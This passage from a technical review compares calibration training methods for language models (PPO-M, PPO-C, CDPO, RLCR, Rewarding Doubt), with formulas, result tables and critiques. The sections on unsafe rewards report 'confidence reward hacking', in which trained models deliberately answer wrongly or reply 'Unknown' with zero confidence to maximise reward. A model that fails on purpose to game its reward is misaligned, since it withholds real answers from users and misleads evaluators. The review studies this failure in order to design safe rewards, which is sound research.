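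In principle the reward model could still learn degrees of confidence. If answers of some kind are chosen in a share $q$ of their pairs, the loss is lowest when the high-rated copy outscores the low-rated copy by $\log\frac{q}{1-q}$, which is 2.2 for $q = 0.9$ and 0.4 for $q = 0.6$. But PPO then maximizes that score, which multiplies the odds of a high rating over a low one by $\left(\frac{q}{1-q}\right)^{1/\beta}$ according to the formula for the ideal tuned model, where $\beta$ is the drift penalty. Leng and colleagues started from $\beta = 0.01$ for Llama, and at that value even $q = 0.6$ gives a factor of $1.5^{100}$. A model trained to that optimum would state high confidence whenever $q$ was above one half.

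### PPO-C: adjusting the reward during training

PPO-C avoids the extra fine-tuning. When a prompt asks for a rating, the training program removes the rating from the model's reply and has the ordinary reward model score the bare answer. The reward model never sees the number, so its bias towards high numbers has nothing to act on. The program then compares the score $\hat r$ with a running average of past scores, $\Delta r$, and computes

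$$r = \hat r + w\,(\hat r - \Delta r)(s - 0.5),$$

where $s$ is the stated confidence on a scale from 0 to 1 and $w$ sets the strength of the correction. After each batch, the running average moves a tenth of the way towards the batch's mean score. A missing rating counts as 0.5, which leaves the score unchanged.

With $w = 2$, the value in the main experiments, and a running average of 1, the rewards are:

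| Score of the bare answer | Confidence 0.1 | Confidence 0.5 | Confidence 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (above average) | 1.2 | 2.0 | 2.8 |
| 0 (below average) | 0.8 | 0.0 | −0.8 |

High confidence pays when the answer scores above average and costs when it scores below. The reward is a straight line in $s$, however, and a straight line has its maximum at one end. Suppose a model's answer has a chance $p$ of scoring 2 and otherwise scores 0. Its expected reward is

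$$2p + 2(2p-1)(s-0.5),$$

which rises with $s$ whenever $p$ is above one half. At $p = 0.6$, stating 0.6 earns 1.24 on average and stating 1.0 earns 1.40. The model does best by claiming certainty at 60%, just as it does at 95%, and by claiming zero confidence at 40%.

PPO-C's reward is therefore not a proper scoring rule. Tan and colleagues do not analyze PPO-C, but they show that, in general, a reward favors honest confidence $c$ only if its slope for right answers is $-(1-c)/c$ times its slope for wrong ones. In the example the slopes are 2 and −2, so the condition holds only at $c = 0.5$. The shape of the reward can matter in practice. *LoVeC* (2025) trains models to attach confidence to long answers. It found that a logarithmic reward, which is a proper scoring rule, worked better than the alternatives it tried.

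The formula also changes how much a better answer raises the reward. Each extra point of $\hat r$ adds $1 + w(s-0.5)$ to the reward. With $w = 2$, that is 1.8 points at a confidence of 0.9 and 0.2 points at 0.1. At zero confidence, an extra point adds nothing, because the reward equals the running average regardless of the answer. If $w$ were above 2, a better answer would lower the reward when confidence was very low.

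These properties hold at the optimum, but the runs were short, which is one reason to expect modest changes. Each run used 20,480 prompts once, in 40 batches of 512, and only a quarter of the single-turn prompts asked for a rating. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* gives another reason. In this kind of reinforcement learning, the model learns only from the confidence values it produces during training, so if it nearly always states 9 or 10, there are few low ratings to reward.

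### CDPO: the same correction inside DPO

CDPO adds PPO-M's two confidence comparisons to the DPO loss. With $r(x,y)$ now standing for DPO's implicit reward ($\beta$ times the log-ratio), the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{CDPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log\sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big) + w\Big(\log\sigma\big(r(\hat x,y_c,h) - r(\hat x,y_c,l)\big) + \log\sigma\big(r(\hat x,y_r,l) - r(\hat x,y_r,h)\big)\Big)\Big].$$

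The first term is ordinary DPO, and Leng and colleagues keep it so that the model doesn't forget how to rank answers. The other two terms have a convenient property. The rating comes after the answer, and both copies contain the same answer, so the answer's own probability cancels:

$$r(\hat x, y, h) - r(\hat x, y, l) = \beta\left[\log\frac{\pi(h \mid \hat x, y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(h \mid \hat x, y)} - \log\frac{\pi(l \mid \hat x, y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(l \mid \hat x, y)}\right].$$

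These terms train only the rating that follows a given answer, so they never directly reward one answer over another. They can still affect accuracy, because the same parameters produce both the rating and the answer. *Rewarding Doubt* (2025) seeks a similar separation in reinforcement learning by having the model generate the answer first and then rewarding only the confidence.

CDPO also avoids the shortage of low ratings. Half the ratings in its training data are from 0 to 3, so the model learns from low ratings even if it would never have given one itself.

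### Preferred answers are not always correct

All three methods treat a rater's preference as a stand-in for correctness, but the two often differ. One of the twelve datasets pairs secure code with vulnerable code, and the rejected program may still run and do what the user asked. In pairs about safety, the rejected answer may be accurate but harmful. Leng and colleagues noticed the problem in mathematics, where two answers close in quality often reach the same solution by different reasoning, so they kept only pairs with a large gap in quality. This removes close calls, but the remaining labels still reflect preference and don't establish that an answer is correct.

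Another problem with PPO-C is that it compares scores across prompts. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, note that preference data determine a reward only up to an amount that depends on the prompt, so training doesn't determine whether a good answer about tax law should outscore a mediocre poem. If poems score around 2 and correct answers on tax law around 0.5, a running average of 1 will reward low confidence in the tax answers and high confidence in the poems. PPO-M doesn't make this comparison because it compares each answer only with itself.

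A running average also doesn't measure how accurate the model is overall. Roughly half of all answers score below average at any time, whether the model is right 90% of the time or 10%. The formula can raise confidence on some answers and lower it on others, but it can't determine the right overall level of confidence.

### Accuracy and calibration on six datasets

Leng and colleagues started from SFT versions of Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B. They compared PPO-M and PPO-C with plain PPO and with a control that used the same rating requests as PPO-M but kept the old reward model. They tested the models on GSM8K, CommonsenseQA, SciQ, TruthfulQA, Object Counting (1,000 questions about how many objects a sentence mentions) and Professional Knowledge (four MMLU subjects, including law and medicine). Each model answered once directly and once after writing out its reasoning.

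The table shows averages over the six datasets, calculated from the paper's figures. The last column is again an upper estimate of average confidence.

| Model and prompt | Training | Accuracy (%) | ECE | AUROC | Accuracy + ECE (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, direct | Plain PPO | 54.1 | 0.411 | 0.545 | 95.2 |
| | Control | 53.8 | 0.459 | 0.506 | 99.7 |
| | PPO-M | 54.4 | 0.375 | 0.556 | 91.9 |
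| | PPO-C | 53.6 | 0.334 | 0.542 | 86.9 |
| Llama 3 8B, reasoning | Plain PPO | 64.4 | 0.298 | 0.579 | 94.2 |
| | Control | 63.9 | 0.348 | 0.538 | 98.7 |
| | PPO-M | 66.1 | 0.256 | 0.573 | 91.6 |
| | PPO-C | 65.8 | 0.208 | 0.575 | 86.7 |
| Mistral 7B, direct | Plain PPO | 55.7 | 0.401 | 0.540 | 95.8 |
| | Control | 55.4 | 0.412 | 0.536 | 96.6 |
| | PPO-M | 55.7 | 0.327 | 0.516 | 88.5 |
| | PPO-C | 55.1 | 0.353 | 0.539 | 90.5 |
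| Mistral 7B, reasoning | Plain PPO | 63.4 | 0.337 | 0.557 | 97.0 |
| | Control | 63.8 | 0.333 | 0.554 | 97.1 |
| | PPO-M | 63.5 | 0.272 | 0.602 | 90.6 |
| | PPO-C | 64.3 | 0.296 | 0.596 | 93.8 |

ECE was lower than with plain PPO in 47 of 48 comparisons, which covered two methods, two models, two prompts and six datasets. The exception was PPO-M for Llama on Professional Knowledge with reasoning, where ECE rose from 0.431 to 0.433.

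Accuracy rose in 24 of the 48 comparisons and fell in the other 24, about what one would expect if the corrections had no general effect on it. With around 1,000 questions in a dataset, chance can easily move the difference between two models' accuracies by two points. Over all six datasets, the standard error of the difference is roughly 0.8 points, before allowing for variation between training runs. The results therefore show no sign of a general loss of accuracy, but they can't rule out a loss of about a point.

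AUROC rose in 29 of the 48 comparisons. Against plain PPO, Leng and colleagues' claim that their methods consistently achieve higher AUROC holds on average only for Mistral with reasoning. The averages barely changed for Llama, and PPO-M lowered the average for Mistral on direct answers.

The corrections reduced average ECE by only 9% to 30%, and the models still overstated their confidence by 20 to 40 points on average.

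Individual datasets show how much these averages hide. Each cell gives the value after plain PPO and then the value after the correction:

| Test | Correction | ECE | AUROC | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, direct, CommonsenseQA | PPO-C | 0.173 → 0.046 | 0.582 → 0.584 | 76.4 → 77.0 |
| Llama, direct, Professional Knowledge | PPO-C | 0.408 → 0.332 | 0.494 → 0.526 | 50.5 → 48.0 |
| Llama, reasoning, TruthfulQA | PPO-C | 0.473 → 0.329 | 0.585 → 0.519 | 41.1 → 46.8 |
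| Llama, reasoning, GSM8K | PPO-M | 0.257 → 0.191 | 0.523 → 0.550 | 73.9 → 77.0 |
| Llama, reasoning, Object Counting | PPO-M | 0.365 → 0.286 | 0.502 → 0.534 | 63.4 → 70.3 |
| Mistral, direct, SciQ | PPO-M | 0.097 → 0.011 | 0.550 → 0.509 | 89.0 → 88.8 |
| Mistral, reasoning, SciQ | PPO-C | 0.113 → 0.085 | 0.579 → 0.695 | 87.7 → 88.6 |

PPO-C does best on CommonsenseQA, where it removes most of the calibration error while accuracy and discrimination hold steady. The clearest loss of accuracy is on Professional Knowledge, where Llama dropped 2.5 points with direct answers and 2.8 with reasoning. When Leng and colleagues varied the strength of the correction, accuracy on the direct answers was 49.1% at $w = 0.5$, 49.0% at $w = 1$ and 48.0% at $w = 2$. The average over all six datasets hardly changed between those settings, so the loss is specific to these questions. Mistral showed no similar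 loss under PPO-C.

### How much of the gain is better confidence

The paper's headline result is that PPO-M cut Llama's ECE on GSM8K by 6.44 points and raised its accuracy by 2.73 points. These figures match the comparison with the control when the model reasons before answering. Compared with plain PPO, ECE fell by 6.57 points and accuracy rose by 3.11 points. Nearly half of that fall in ECE comes from the extra correct answers.

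On Object Counting, higher accuracy accounts for an even larger share of the drop in ECE. PPO-M lowered Llama's ECE by 7.9 points, while accuracy rose by 6.9 points and stated confidence fell only from almost 100% to about 99%.

It isn't clear why correcting confidence should improve counting. The limit on response length might have contributed. Models had at most 256 tokens for their reasoning and answer, so a model that wrote shorter explanations would reach the limit less often.

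The Mistral result on SciQ has the opposite problem. An ECE of 0.011 looks almost perfect, but an AUROC of 0.509 is barely above chance. A model that stated 9 out of 10 every time would do about as well. The same is roughly true of this model on all six datasets:

| Mistral 7B after PPO-M, direct answers | Accuracy (%) | ECE | ECE if it always stated 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 10.2 | 0.796 | 0.798 |
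| Object Counting | 48.3 | 0.425 | 0.417 |
| Professional Knowledge | 50.2 | 0.372 | 0.398 |
| TruthfulQA | 60.7 | 0.245 | 0.293 |
| CommonsenseQA | 76.3 | 0.116 | 0.138 |
| SciQ | 88.8 | 0.011 | 0.012 |

In this setting, PPO-M seems mostly to have replaced one habitual confidence rating with another. In the paper's plots of token probabilities on TruthfulQA, the plain PPO model favors 10 and the PPO-M model favors 9, which fits this interpretation. Such a change lowers ECE wherever a model is overconfident, and brings it close to zero on any dataset where accuracy is near 90%. Mistral did better when it reasoned first, with PPO-M raising average AUROC from 0.557 to 0.602, so its confidence became somewhat more informative.

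Plain PPO gave a lower ECE than SFT in 9 of 12 tests on Llama, but in only 4 of 12 on Mistral. On Llama, the corrections therefore mostly reduced overconfidence that the SFT model already had, rather than undoing harm from PPO.

### How fragile the recipe is

Several variations lost the benefit entirely when tested on Llama with direct answers. In that setting, average ECE was 0.411 for plain PPO and 0.459 for the control. When Leng and colleagues froze PPO-C's running average at its starting value, average ECE was 0.456, probably because training raises scores, so almost every answer soon exceeds a fixed threshold and is rewarded for high confidence.

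Retraining the reward model on both the ordinary preference loss and the new one gave 0.453. (The comparison row in that test repeats a PPO-C variant's figures, but PPO-M's main results also beat the combined loss on every dataset.) Using PPO-M's reward model inside PPO-C gave 0.436 and lowered accuracy on Professional Knowledge to 42.2%, from 50.5% after plain PPO. Leng and colleagues suggest that a reward model retrained on rated answers may score answers poorly when their ratings have been removed.

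Other choices mattered less. PPO-M's calibration did not change consistently when the share of single-turn prompts asking for a rating rose from 25% to 100%. Scaling PPO-C's adjustment by the size of the answer's own score gave almost the same average ECE at $w = 1$ as the original formula. Stronger settings of PPO-C, however, lowered scores on conversation benchmarks, a decline that accuracy tests can't detect.

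### CDPO's larger gains and clearer cost

For CDPO, Leng and colleagues took models that had already gone through DPO and trained them further on the rated pairs. Their control continued ordinary DPO on the same pairs without ratings. The Llama model here is a different version from the one in the PPO experiments. These are again averages over the six datasets:

| Model and prompt | Training | Accuracy (%) | ECE | AUROC |
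|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, direct | DPO | 55.7 | 0.395 | 0.553 |
| | Control | 56.4 | 0.325 | 0.541 |
| | CDPO | 56.4 | 0.264 | 0.609 |
| Mistral 7B, reasoning | DPO | 63.9 | 0.329 | 0.564 |
| | Control | 65.8 | 0.241 | 0.609 |
| | CDPO | 65.3 | 0.184 | 0.657 |
| Llama 3 8B, direct | DPO | 48.7 | 0.498 | 0.532 |
| | Control | 49.0 | 0.488 | 0.538 |
| | CDPO | 49.6 | 0.329 | 0.579 |
| Llama 3 8B, reasoning | DPO | 60.6 | 0.348 | 0.577 |
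| | Control | 59.9 | 0.348 | 0.580 |
| | CDPO | 58.8 | 0.258 | 0.628 |

This is the strongest calibration result in the paper. CDPO raised AUROC over the original DPO model in all 24 tests, so it did more than lower every rating by the same amount. In the paper's histograms, CDPO's ratings cover more of the scale than PPO-M's. The low ratings in CDPO's training data may explain the difference, although the two experiments also used different starting models and losses.

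Part of CDPO's reduction in ECE comes from the data. Ordinary DPO on the same pairs, without ratings, achieved about half of CDPO's full reduction on Mistral but almost none of it on Llama.

With direct answers on SciQ, the Mistral control had an ECE of 0.015 and an AUROC of 0.522, while CDPO had an ECE of 0.097 and an AUROC of 0.724. CDPO's ECE was much worse, probably because the model had become underconfident on these easy questions. But its confidence ratings were far better at distinguishing correct answers from mistakes, and anyone with some labeled examples could correct their overall level afterwards.

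CDPO lowered Llama's accuracy on two reasoning tests, from 64.8% to 56.7% on Object Counting and from 57.7% to 52.8% on GSM8K. The drop on Object Counting is too large to be explained by the choice of questions. The control also fell, to 62.1% and 53.9%, so the extra training accounts for most of the loss on GSM8K but only a third of it on Object Counting. Mistral's accuracy on GSM8K rose with CDPO, from 57.2% to 61.6%. Leng and colleagues say in the main text that CDPO doesn't compromise accuracy, but they acknowledge some degradation in their limitations and suggest tuning the settings or designing a better dataset.

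With direct answers, CDPO cut Mistral's ECE by 64% on TruthfulQA, 71% on CommonsenseQA and 40% on Professional Knowledge. The reported cut of more than half on all three therefore doesn't hold for Professional Knowledge.

### Later reward-model corrections and critiques

Newer reward models still have the bias, and *One Bias After Another* proposes a way to reduce it without retraining. The method compares the reward model's internal activity on answers that begin "I'm not entirely sure" with its activity on the same answers stated directly. The average difference gives a direction $p$ that represents hedging. The correction then subtracts that direction from the activity $h$ before the model computes its score:

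$$h_{\text{new}} = h - \alpha\,(p^{\top} h)\,p.$$

Setting $\alpha = 1$ removes the direction completely. All five corrected reward models preferred direct answers on questions where they had ranked the options correctly and preferred hedged answers where they hadn't. Average accuracy on RewardBench 2, a newer version of the benchmark, stayed at 70.1%.

A second test added "low", "medium" or "high" confidence to the answers and used a separate direction for each label. It measured the correlation between the confidence label each reward model preferred and whether the model had picked the right answer. For one 8-billion-parameter Qwen model, full-strength correction raised the correlation from 0.18 to 0.39. For two Llama models, it removed useful information, and the correlations fell from 0.27 to 0.10 and from 0.35 to 0.13. Half strength preserved or improved them. A developer would therefore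 need questions with known answers to choose the strength, which makes the method less appealing because it no longer works from preferences alone. The study also didn't train a chat model against the corrected confidence scores, so it doesn't show how they would affect a chat model's accuracy.

Lamparth and colleagues explain why that omission matters. When a developer removes one bias from a reward, training still pushes the model towards whatever else raises the score. To demonstrate this, they trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model with GRPO and subtracted a length penalty from the reward. At the strongest penalty, average length fell from 204 tokens to 170, as intended. But stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84, AUROC fell from 0.72 to 0.65, and accuracy on TriviaQA fell from 56% to 41%. The penalty very probably caused these changes, because none of them appeared in runs without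 it and each setting used four training runs.

Correcting length damaged confidence in that experiment. Nobody has shown that correcting confidence causes similar damage elsewhere, but Leng and colleagues' tests might have missed it. In the length experiment, accuracy on MMLU's multiple-choice questions did not change, and the loss appeared only when the model had to recall facts in its own words. Four of the six datasets used for PPO-M and PPO-C are multiple choice and the other two ask for a number, so none of them tests this kind of recall.

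Lamparth and colleagues also prove that no score computed on a fixed set of answers, such as RewardBench accuracy, can establish that a correction worked. The same corrected reward model can help one chat model and harm another, depending on where training starts. They cite Ivison and colleagues, who found that the reward model with the highest RewardBench score produced the weakest PPO model. PPO-M's steady 82% on unrated pairs is therefore reassuring, but it doesn't establish that the correction worked. Lamparth and colleagues recommend training at least two different chat models against the corrected reward and reporting changes in length, confidence and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) along with accuracy. None of the 30 published corrections they reviewed was reported in enough detail to meet this standard.

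Leng and colleagues come closer than most to answering this question, because they trained two chat models and measured both confidence and accuracy. But they report no error bars, and their main results don't cover length or sycophancy. As of late 2026, nobody seems to have independently replicated PPO-M or PPO-C. Repeating the Llama runs with several random seeds and adding a test of factual recall would show whether the gains on Object Counting and the losses on Professional Knowledge come from the corrections or from chance.

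## Rewarding a model for honest confidence

PPO-M, PPO-C and CDPO rely on raters' preferences, but a developer with an answer key can reward a model directly for stating a confidence that matches the outcome. Most research on such rewards uses mathematics, code and factual questions that a program can check, so it belongs to RLVR rather than preference tuning.

The reward formulas work with any yes-or-no verdict on an answer, and *Rewarding Doubt* suggests that a reward model trained on human preferences could supply that verdict. The chat model would then learn to state the probability that raters approve of its answer, not the probability that the answer is true. The accuracy losses are weaker evidence about chat, because they were measured on questions with a single correct answer.

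### The RLCR reward

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, proposed reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR). The model reasons, answers, writes a short analysis of what might be wrong, and states a confidence $q$ between 0 and 1. Its reward is

$$R = z - (q - z)^2,$$

where $z$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The first term is the ordinary RLVR reward, and the second is the answer's contribution to the Brier score. At a confidence of 0.9, a right answer earns 0.99 and a wrong one −0.81.

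If an answer has a chance $p$ of being right, its expected reward is

$$p - \big[p(1-q)^2 + (1-p)q^2\big] = p^2 - (q-p)^2.$$

The best confidence is therefore $q = p$, whereas PPO-C's linear reward favors 0 or 1. With honest confidence, the expected reward is $p^2$, so it is higher for answers that are more likely to be correct. Suppose a model could answer "politician" with a 60% chance of being right or "architect" with a 30% chance. The expected reward with honest confidence is 0.36 for "politician" and 0.09 for "architect", compared with 0 for deliberate nonsense given with zero confidence.

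The correctness term is essential because, with the squared error alone, the expected rewards would be −0.24 for "politician", −0.21 for "architect" and 0 for nonsense, so nonsense would earn the most. Damani and colleagues tried training with only the squared error on a model that had already been through RLVR. It soon gave empty or trivial answers with a confidence of 0, so its Brier score was perfect and its accuracy was zero.

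RLCR rewards a model less for improving on hard questions than on easy ones. Raising the chance of a right answer from 0.8 to 0.9 adds 0.17 to the expected reward, but raising it from 0.1 to 0.2 adds only 0.03. Under a correctness-only reward, either improvement adds 0.1.

The guarantee also depends on a yes-or-no verdict. With graded scores, the formula can favor a predictable, mediocre answer over one that is better on average. Suppose a judge scores essays from 0 to 1 and a developer puts that score in place of $z$. If a dull essay always scores 0.5, the model can state a confidence of exactly 0.5 and get a reward of 0.5. A bolder essay that scores 1 in 60% of cases and 0 in the rest has a higher average score, 0.6, but its average reward is at most 0.36 because no single confidence matches both outcomes.

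### RLCR's results in and out of domain

Damani and colleagues mainly trained the base version of Qwen2.5 7B with GRPO, which samples several responses to each question and compares each response's reward with the group's average. They trained one set of models on HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from two paragraphs. They removed one or both of those paragraphs from two-thirds of the 20,000 training examples, so that the model would often have good reason to be unsure. They trained another set on 15,000 problems from Big-Math, a large mathematics dataset. The last three columns average over five or six datasets from other domains.

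| Training | Accuracy (%) | ECE | AUROC | Accuracy elsewhere (%) | ECE elsewhere | AUROC elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA: RLVR | 63.0 | 0.37 | 0.50 | 53.9 | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| HotpotQA: RLVR with classifier | 63.0 | 0.07 | 0.66 | 53.9 | 0.24 | 0.58 |
| HotpotQA: RLCR | 62.1 | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56.2 | 0.21 | 0.68 |
| Mathematics: RLVR | 72.9 | 0.26 | 0.47 | 52.5 | 0.49 | 0.52 |
| Mathematics: RLVR with classifier | 72.9 | 0.10 | 0.78 | 52.5 | 0.33 | 0.55 |
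| Mathematics: RLCR | 72.7 | 0.10 | 0.67 | 50.9 | 0.25 | 0.60 |
| Mathematics: SFT, then RLCR | 72.2 | 0.08 | 0.78 | 43.8 | 0.18 | 0.66 |

On HotpotQA, the RLVR model's stated confidence was close to 100% on every question. RLCR removed nearly all of the calibration error. Confidence fell, and the rise in AUROC shows that it also became useful for telling correct answers from incorrect ones. The 0.9-point loss in accuracy could easily be due to chance on 1,000 questions. Outside the training domain, RLCR's ECE of 0.21 to 0.25 is much lower than RLVR's but still a serious error.

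The classifier in the table is a second 7-billion-parameter model that predicts whether the RLVR model's answer is right. It did nearly as well as RLCR in domain and was better at separating right answers from wrong ones on mathematics, but it was less reliable elsewhere. It also requires running two models.

The team repeated the HotpotQA experiment with two models that had already been through post-training. Accuracy was 0.4 points lower with RLCR than with RLVR for OLMo 2 7B Instruct and 0.9 points lower for Qwen3 8B. ECE fell from 0.38 to 0.09 for OLMo 2 and from 0.36 to 0.23 for Qwen3. RLCR was less accurate than RLVR in all four in-domain comparisons, each time by less than one point.

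The low accuracy in the last row, 43.8%, came mostly from a formatting problem. Before RLCR, this model had gone through SFT on 500 examples with better-written analyses of uncertainty. On unfamiliar questions, it often reached the right answer in its reasoning and then put an unrelated number in the answer field. Adding a line to the prompt that told it not to do this raised accuracy to 49.8%.

RLCR also makes responses longer, because the model writes out its doubts. On HotpotQA they averaged 249 tokens, against 92 for RLVR. When Damani and colleagues told the RLCR model to skip the analysis, it used 113 tokens, with an accuracy of 61.7% and an ECE of 0.09. Most of the calibration gain therefore came from the reward rather than the extra writing.

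### When deliberate errors pay

The logarithmic score is also a proper scoring rule, so it might seem a natural substitute for the squared error. A right answer would earn $1 + \ln q$ and a wrong one $\ln(1-q)$. Honest confidence would still be best for any given answer, but its expected reward would be

$$p + p\ln p + (1-p)\ln(1-p),$$

which is −0.31 at $p = 0.3$. A deliberate wrong answer with zero confidence earns 0, so the model does better by failing on purpose.

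Damani and colleagues built a toy task to test this. The model saw up to five draws from an unknown distribution over five options and had to predict the next draw. The prompt also allowed an invalid answer, −1, with zero confidence. After training with RLCR, Qwen2.5 7B predicted correctly 34.4% of the time, with an ECE of 0.02. After training with the logarithmic version, it gave the invalid answer almost every time. Its accuracy was 0%, while its ECE and Brier score were both 0, the best possible score on each.

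This escape was unusually easy to find because the prompt included it as an option. The logarithmic version still reached 59.5% accuracy and an ECE of 0.07 on HotpotQA.

Tan and colleagues call such deliberate failure confidence reward hacking, and they show that the squared error can cause it too. If its weight doubles, the expected reward for an honest answer becomes

$$p - 2p(1-p) = 2p^2 - p.$$

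At $p = 0.3$ this is −0.12, so a deliberate wrong answer at zero confidence again earns a higher reward. The same is true whenever the model's chance of being right is below one half. For any weight $k$ above 1, this threshold is $1 - 1/k$. It reaches zero at $k = 1$, so RLCR uses that weight, the largest that never favors a deliberate wrong answer.

### Conditions for a safe reward

Let $f(c)$ be the reward for a right answer with confidence $c$ and $g(c)$ the reward for a wrong one. Tan and colleagues require three things of a safe reward:

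- Higher confidence never lowers the reward for a right answer and never raises it for a wrong one.
- Honest confidence gives the highest expected reward.
- With honest confidence, the expected reward never falls as the chance of being right rises.

They prove that these requirements hold exactly when

$$\frac{f'(c)}{c-1} = \frac{g'(c)}{c} \le 0 \quad\text{for all } c \text{ between 0 and 1}, \qquad\text{and}\qquad f(0^+) \ge g(0^+),$$

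where $0^+$ means the limit as confidence approaches zero. The equality, the same slope condition that PPO-C's reward fails, comes from setting the slope of $p f(c) + (1-p) g(c)$ to zero at $c = p$. If the shared value is strictly negative, honest confidence is the only best choice.

The last inequality prevents hacking. The expected reward for an honest answer is $p f(p) + (1-p) g(p)$, and its slope is $f(p) - g(p)$. Since $f$ rises with confidence and $g$ falls, this slope is smallest when confidence is near zero. A developer therefore only has to check that, at zero confidence, a right answer earns at least as much as a wrong one.

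| Reward | Right answer, $f(c)$ | Wrong answer, $g(c)$ | $f - g$ near zero confidence | Safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | $1$ | $0$ | 1 | Yes, but indifferent to confidence |
| RLCR | $1-(1-c)^2$ | $-c^2$ | 0 | Yes |
| Doubled squared error | $1-2(1-c)^2$ | $-2c^2$ | −1 | No |
| Logarithmic | $1+\ln c$ | $\ln(1-c)$ | $-\infty$ | No |
| Squared error alone | $-(1-c)^2$ | $-c^2$ | −1 | No |
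| Brier-log hybrid | $c$ | $c+\ln(1-c)$ | 0 | Yes |

Safe rewards are closely related to the exams with penalties that Kalai and colleagues proposed. A right answer scores 1, an abstention scores 0, and a wrong answer loses $t/(1-t)$, so answering raises the expected score only when confidence exceeds $t$. Suppose a model takes the exam at every threshold $t$ at once and answers only those whose threshold is below its stated confidence. Tan and colleagues prove that any weighted total of the exam scores is a safe reward. Weighting each exam by $2(1-t)$ gives exactly the RLCR reward.

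### What happened with unsafe rewards

Tan and colleagues then trained Qwen2.5 3B Instruct with safe and unsafe rewards. For one dataset, they removed two sources at random from each HotpotQA question, which makes a question harder if the sources were relevant. Another dataset, DeepMath, contains difficult mathematics problems. The table gives accuracy on easy, medium and hard questions.

| Reward | Modified HotpotQA | DeepMath |
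|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 0.63, 0.43, 0.21 | 0.53, 0.39, 0.42 |
| RLCR | 0.63, 0.42, 0.20 | 0.51, 0.38, 0.40 |
| Doubled squared error | 0.53, 0.23, 0.10 | 0.00, 0.00, 0.00 |
| Logarithmic | 0.20, 0.06, 0.02 | 0.00, 0.00, 0.00 |
| Logarithmic, smaller weight | 0.63, 0.42, 0.21 | 0.53, 0.41, 0.43 |
| Brier-log hybrid | 0.61, 0.40, 0.19 | 0.33, 0.23, 0.29 |

The doubled penalty had the effect the theory predicts. On modified HotpotQA, the model lost about 16% of its right answers on easy questions but more than half on hard ones, where giving up could raise its reward the most. On DeepMath it gave up entirely. Near the end of one training run, it was replying "Unknown" with a confidence of 0, a failure that calibration measures alone would not reveal.

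An unsafe reward doesn't always lead to hacking. On Big-Math, the same doubled penalty left accuracy within half a point of the correctness-only baseline at every level of difficulty. The logarithmic reward led to hacking in this 3-billion-parameter model on modified HotpotQA, but not in Damani and colleagues' 7-billion-parameter model on similar data. Tan and colleagues don't establish exactly when hacking occurs. Reducing the weight of the logarithmic term to about 0.19 makes the reward safe at all confidences above 0.5%, and no hacking appeared at that setting.

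Safe rewards mostly kept accuracy close to the baseline. Tan and colleagues tested seven rewards that respond to confidence, using four datasets, and accuracy was within 2.5 points of correctness-only training in all but two runs. Both exceptions were on DeepMath, where the Brier-log hybrid lost 13 to 20 points and a reward that also penalizes overconfidence heavily lost about 3.

The safety proof covers what a model gains at the optimum but doesn't guarantee that training reaches it. The penalty for a wrong answer at 99% confidence is 3.6 under the hybrid and 0.98 under RLCR. Such large penalties may destabilize training when a model starts out overconfident, though Tan and colleagues did not establish the cause.

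The RLCR results also suggest a small loss of accuracy. Across the four datasets, models trained with RLCR were less accurate than models trained only for correctness in nine of ten difficulty groups, by at most 2.1 points.

### Rewarding only the confidence

Another way to protect accuracy is to reward only the confidence, as *Rewarding Doubt* does. It treats the finished answer as fixed text and uses PPO to train the model's confidence $q$, with a reward of $\log q$ for a right answer and $\log(1-q)$ for a wrong one. Keeping $q$ slightly above 0 and slightly below 1 prevents infinite penalties. The logarithm is harmless in this design because the model can't increase its reward by changing its answer.

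Rewarding Doubt started from a finished chat model, Llama 3 8B Instruct, which makes its experiment closer to ordinary preference tuning than most. On TriviaQA, the training cut ECE from 0.346 to 0.023 and raised AUROC from 0.59 to 0.86, while accuracy stayed at 63.1%. In the same test, PPO-M had an ECE of 0.33 and PPO-C 0.36, and neither had an AUROC above about 0.54. The gap shows how much training with known correct answers can help, although Rewarding Doubt also had the advantage of training on TriviaQA questions.

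The benefit carried over only partly to other subjects. On MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, ECE fell from 0.448 to 0.115. On CommonsenseQA, ECE didn't improve (0.282 before, 0.293 after), but AUROC rose from 0.54 to 0.64.

As with CDPO, training can still change the answers through the shared parameters. Across five models, accuracy on TriviaQA changed by between −1.7 and +1.4 points. Llama 3.1 8B lost the most, falling from 66.6% to 65.0%.

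Damani and colleagues tried a similar approach on their RLVR model, using the squared error to reward only the analysis and the confidence. Accuracy held at 62.0% and ECE fell to 0.08, but AUROC was only 0.53, compared with 0.69 for RLCR. They suggest that a model already trained with RLVR may be a poor starting point because its outputs have become less varied.

### Correcting the answer letter after RLVR

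All these rewards act on stated confidence. Yaldiz and colleagues instead studied the probability a model gives its answer letter, which SFT calibrated better than RLVR in their tests. But their SFT models answered immediately, while their RLVR models reasoned first. Reasoning improves answers and also pushes the probability of the final letter close to 1, so the comparison doesn't show that accuracy and calibration conflict.

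They showed the second effect by replacing the model's reasoning with reasoning from another question that led to a different answer. The model changed its answer in 92% to 100% of cases, and the new answer letter still had a probability close to 1.

For the same reason, ordinary RLVR has almost no well-calibrated responses to favor. Yaldiz and colleagues sampled 64 responses per question from three Qwen3 models. In 95% to nearly 100% of the responses, the model gave its answer letter a probability above 0.99.

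Their correction therefore trains the answer letter separately and keeps the usual GRPO objective for the reasoning tokens. The letter's target is a probability of 1 if the answer is right, and an equal probability for every option if it is wrong. The table shows results averaged across models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters, with ECE in percentage points.

| Test | SFT: accuracy, ECE | RLVR: accuracy, ECE | Corrected RLVR: accuracy, ECE |
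|---|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA | 76.3, 7.4 | 79.8, 18.7 | 78.4, 13.1 |
| OpenBookQA | 86.9, 4.6 | 91.1, 7.7 | 92.5, 3.0 |
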